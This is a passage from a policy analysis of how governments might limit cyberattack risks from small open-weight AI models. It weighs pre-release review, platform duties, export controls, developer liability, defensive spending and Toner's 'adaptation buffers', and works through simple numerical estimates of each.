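Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, in which a developer opens a model further only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers under federal oversight. Clark explains in *Import AI 465* that developers of frontier models would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and that the arrangement could later become law.

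Delaying a small model's release by 30 days to give defenders time to prepare would usually achieve little. The delay is shorter than the 43 days organisations typically take to fix a known flaw. If the model is also about a year behind the frontier, defenders with access to closed models have already had something stronger for months, so an extra month with a weaker model would hardly help them. Defenders without that access, perhaps because the closed models are restricted or too expensive, would have to wait longer for a tool they could use.

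Early access makes more sense when a small model can do something unusual for its size. The 7-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained to find flaws is an example. If a developer were about to publish a much better one, the maintainers of widely used software would benefit from running it first.

A review also needs someone with the power to act on its results. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could release a model despite bad results, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

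### Duties on platforms

MacCarthy accepts that testing has no force unless the government can ban models that fail. He would enforce a ban through intermediaries. He argues that attackers have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also focuses on firms that provide access to models, although it opposes export controls.

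This could work reasonably well for large open models, because few attackers own the cluster needed to run one. But a small model doesn't need a rented server, and its weights fit on a USB stick, so someone who can't find them on Hugging Face can get them from a foreign site or a friend. ARTEX kept spreading after its code disappeared from GitHub, which suggests that one site acting alone can achieve little.

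MacCarthy responds that governments ban plenty of things that criminals still obtain, including guns and pirated films, and that a ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. That is probably right, but ordinary companies and users don't attack hospitals, so the benefit would have to come from casual attackers who give up when a model is hard to find. Nobody has measured how many would.

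Platforms might also struggle to recognise a banned model. A site can block exact copies by comparing each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with a list of banned ones. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, and storing the model with fewer bits per parameter changes most of the file. Casper and colleagues list tracing modified models as a technical problem that still needs research.

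More modest duties look easier to meet. A platform could check the identity of people who download models built specifically for hacking, much as Cisco did with its two smaller Antares models. It could also watch for abuse of models it runs on its own servers, such as the LameHug malware's requests to Hugging Face.

### Where export controls can act

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The American government has tried or considered applying controls at several points, which differ greatly in how effective they could be against a model that fits on one GPU.

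Regulation can restrict access to a closed model. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks and ended when the company agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. But the government did get Anthropic to add the safeguards.

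Competitors quickly took advantage. A July article in Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The article calls these announcements a response to the controls. The marketing may have been a response, but developing a model takes longer than a day, so at least GLM-5.2 would presumably have been released anyway.

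The government can also control computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule might slow the training of large models, but small ones need much less computing power. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, training Qwen3-30B-A3B from scratch takes about 450,000 GPU-hours, or 19 days on 1,000 cards. One server with eight cards could repeat Alibaba's distillation of its 8-billion-parameter model in just over nine days.

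Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a similar reason for doubting Khawam's approach: smaller models are becoming more valuable without needing the most advanced chips, and "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends export controls as only one of several layers of governance. A Just Security article on technological competition with China accepts that controls may gain time, but questions whether they can succeed when developers on every continent are adapting open models. Another Just Security article proposes matching the form of release to each model's risk instead of trying to keep published weights from particular countries.

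None of this refutes Khawam, since he doesn't claim that controls work everywhere. The best time to control the weights themselves is before publication, and for a Chinese model only the Chinese government can easily do that. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering AI export restrictions that would cover open weights. Uren suspected that the steady supply of very capable open models was ending, but it hadn't ended by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

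Chinese restrictions would also affect large models more than small ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Google, OpenAI, IBM and Mistral have published small ones, and the Qwen models already in circulation would remain available.

### Making developers liable

Liability would let victims sue a developer whose carelessness contributed to an attack. The September Senate draft includes a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. A duty of care generally requires taking reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Liability is attractive for small models because the risk of being sued gives developers a reason to be careful, so no official has to examine each release.

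That reason is weak if the developer couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in losses. The expected harm is

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000.

A start-up with assets of $200,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2,000. It has little financial reason to spend $20,000 on tests, even if the tests would prevent most of the harm.

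Victims would also have to show which model the attacker used, and they seldom know. Even if they found out, the developer might be abroad, or someone else might have made the dangerous version by modifying the original. Casper and colleagues observe that such long supply chains make it hard to decide who is accountable.

Legislators could place the duty on companies that publish the original weights, such as Google, which can pay damages and whose decisions affect many later versions. Such a company might stop publishing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes a safe harbour for open-weight models, out of concern that Chinese developers have become the world's default source. A safe harbour usually protects a company from being sued if it meets set conditions. A law could combine the two ideas by making adequate testing one of those conditions.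 That would suit large publishers better than individuals, who may be unable to pay for the tests.

### Spending on defence instead

Uren thinks open models have made the dispute over restricting closed ones largely irrelevant. He wrote in June 2026, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In his view, routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and no safeguard can distinguish a criminal from a professional tester without information about the person's intent. He calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and put more of their effort into securing public and private systems.

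That world hadn't arrived by December. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but it needs several linked servers. As long as models this capable need that much hardware, attackers who want to use one will usually depend on a hosting company or cloud provider, so regulators could apply MacCarthy's proposals to those companies. Uren's argument is stronger for the abilities that small models already have.

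Better defence also works against every kind of model, and against attackers who use none. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and sometimes military force. The policy was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The nearest equivalent for a small model is a gaming graphics card, which anyone can buy in a shop.

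Spending money doesn't automatically make systems secure. A government that chose this option would have to pay for people to install patches and for equipment to replace devices that no longer receive them. Attackers would still have access to the models while this work was being done.

### Using the lag as preparation time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, suggests organising that work around "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, describes a buffer as the time society has to adapt between the first demonstration of an ability, usually at high cost, and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner starts from a common view among people concerned about AI safety, that advanced models will make it easier to hack critical infrastructure or release bioweapons and that enough people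 would do so. She thinks making good use of the buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop such abilities from spreading. Clark quotes AISI drawing a similar lesson from its own estimate of the lag, which leaves defenders "a short window to prepare".

Whether the window is long enough depends on how the time gets used:

time to spare = lag − (time to notice the ability + time to find and repair flaws + time to install the repairs).

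Suppose officials need one month to notice an ability and software makers need four to find and repair the flaws it exposes. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for fixing known flaws, which adds about 1.4 months and brings the total to 6.4. The table applies this total to the lags from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 example.

| Who gains the ability | Lag behind the closed model | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
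| Users of large open models, short tasks | 4 months | −2.4 months |
| Users of large open models, long attacks | 7 months | 0.6 months |
| Owners of a gaming card, short tasks | 7–13 months | 0.6 to 6.6 months |
| Owners of a gaming card, long attacks | 10–16 months | 3.6 to 9.6 months |

On these assumptions, defenders would be ready before models that run on gaming cards gained the ability, but might be too late for large open models. Even the positive figures are optimistic, because 43 days is only a median and organisations leave many flaws without a full fix.

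To use a buffer, a government has to know that it has started, which means testing closed frontier models early and with their safeguards off. It also has to measure how long small models take to catch up. Defenders need access to the strongest models before attackers get similar capabilities, and schools, hospitals and small firms need help installing the fixes that software makers produce. Someone in government has to be responsible for starting this work, because the time could easily be wasted.

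The buffer can also shrink without warning, for example if a frontier developer publishes a small model directly or someone builds a better harness. Release rules and export controls could lengthen it, so they don't necessarily conflict with Toner's approach. A control that delays an ability by three months is worth having if defenders use that time.

### What wider rules would cost

Compulsory tests would burden the smallest developers most. If a full test costs $50,000, that is 0.05% of the budget for a company that spends $100 million on training a model. A distillation run like Alibaba's costs a few thousand dollars, so a university group doing similar work might pay ten times as much for the test as for the training. Many such groups would stop publishing weights, and other researchers would lose models to study. A screening test that took an afternoon on one GPU would avoid most of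 this cost.

The wider economic loss is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite studies estimating that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. But they acknowledge that little research covers advanced open-weight models, and these figures don't measure how much a testing rule would take away.

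Rules on open models would also protect companies that sell closed ones. Uren's July article cites an Axios report in which a single anonymous source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The compulsory tests that OpenAI has requested would apply to OpenAI too, but it can afford them much more easily than a start-up can. Legislators could reduce this advantage by having a public body run the tests for free.

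A ban on small open-weight models would also hurt defenders. A hospital or bank would obey it but a criminal might not, so a poorly enforced ban could leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. Organisations that can't send their data to a closed provider and can afford only a small model would lose the most.

### Why the same evidence leads to opposite conclusions

Suppose new tests showed that a model running on a gaming graphics card could take over most badly maintained company networks. People who favour wider rules would say that compute thresholds missed dangerous models and that the law should cover them. Uren would probably say that such models were already on thousands of computers and that release rules had become useless. Both sides would accept the tests. MacCarthy and Uren even agree that a blanket ban on foreign open models would be a mistake.

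They differ partly over whether an imperfect rule is worth having, and the answer depends on the kind of attack. If each attacker can break into only a few organisations, a rule that keeps 30% of them from getting a model might prevent close to 30% of the harm. A worm that spreads by itself needs only one attacker. With ten people willing to release one, and an independent 30% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all is

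0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0006%.

A person chose the targets in most recorded attacks, which supports the view that partial control helps. The Toronto experiment suggests that partial control could help much less in the future.

The number of developers matters in the same way. If only five companies in the world could produce a dangerous small model, and each had a 95% chance of obeying a release rule, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 77% (0.95<sup>5</sup>). With twenty companies, it would be 36%. Supporters of wider rules tend to think of the few firms that publish the original weights, while sceptics count everyone who can fine-tune or distil a model, a group so large that the chance of full compliance is close to zero.

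People also disagree about how much the next release would add to the risk. If small models are still improving quickly, as the jump between two Qwen generations in Palisade's tests suggests, stopping a future model could prevent harm that existing ones can't cause. If most of the improvement comes from better harnesses, the dangerous models may already be public, in which case a release rule would come too late.

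Finally, the two sides expect different things of other governments. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China can cooperate on narrow technical risks, as they already do against online scam centres, and that Washington could gain leverage by making its safety rules a condition of selling in the American market. He also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to stop only law-abiding Americans while criminals abroad download the weights. Market access gives Washington leverage over companies that want American customers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, but not over an anonymous developer who gives away a modified model.
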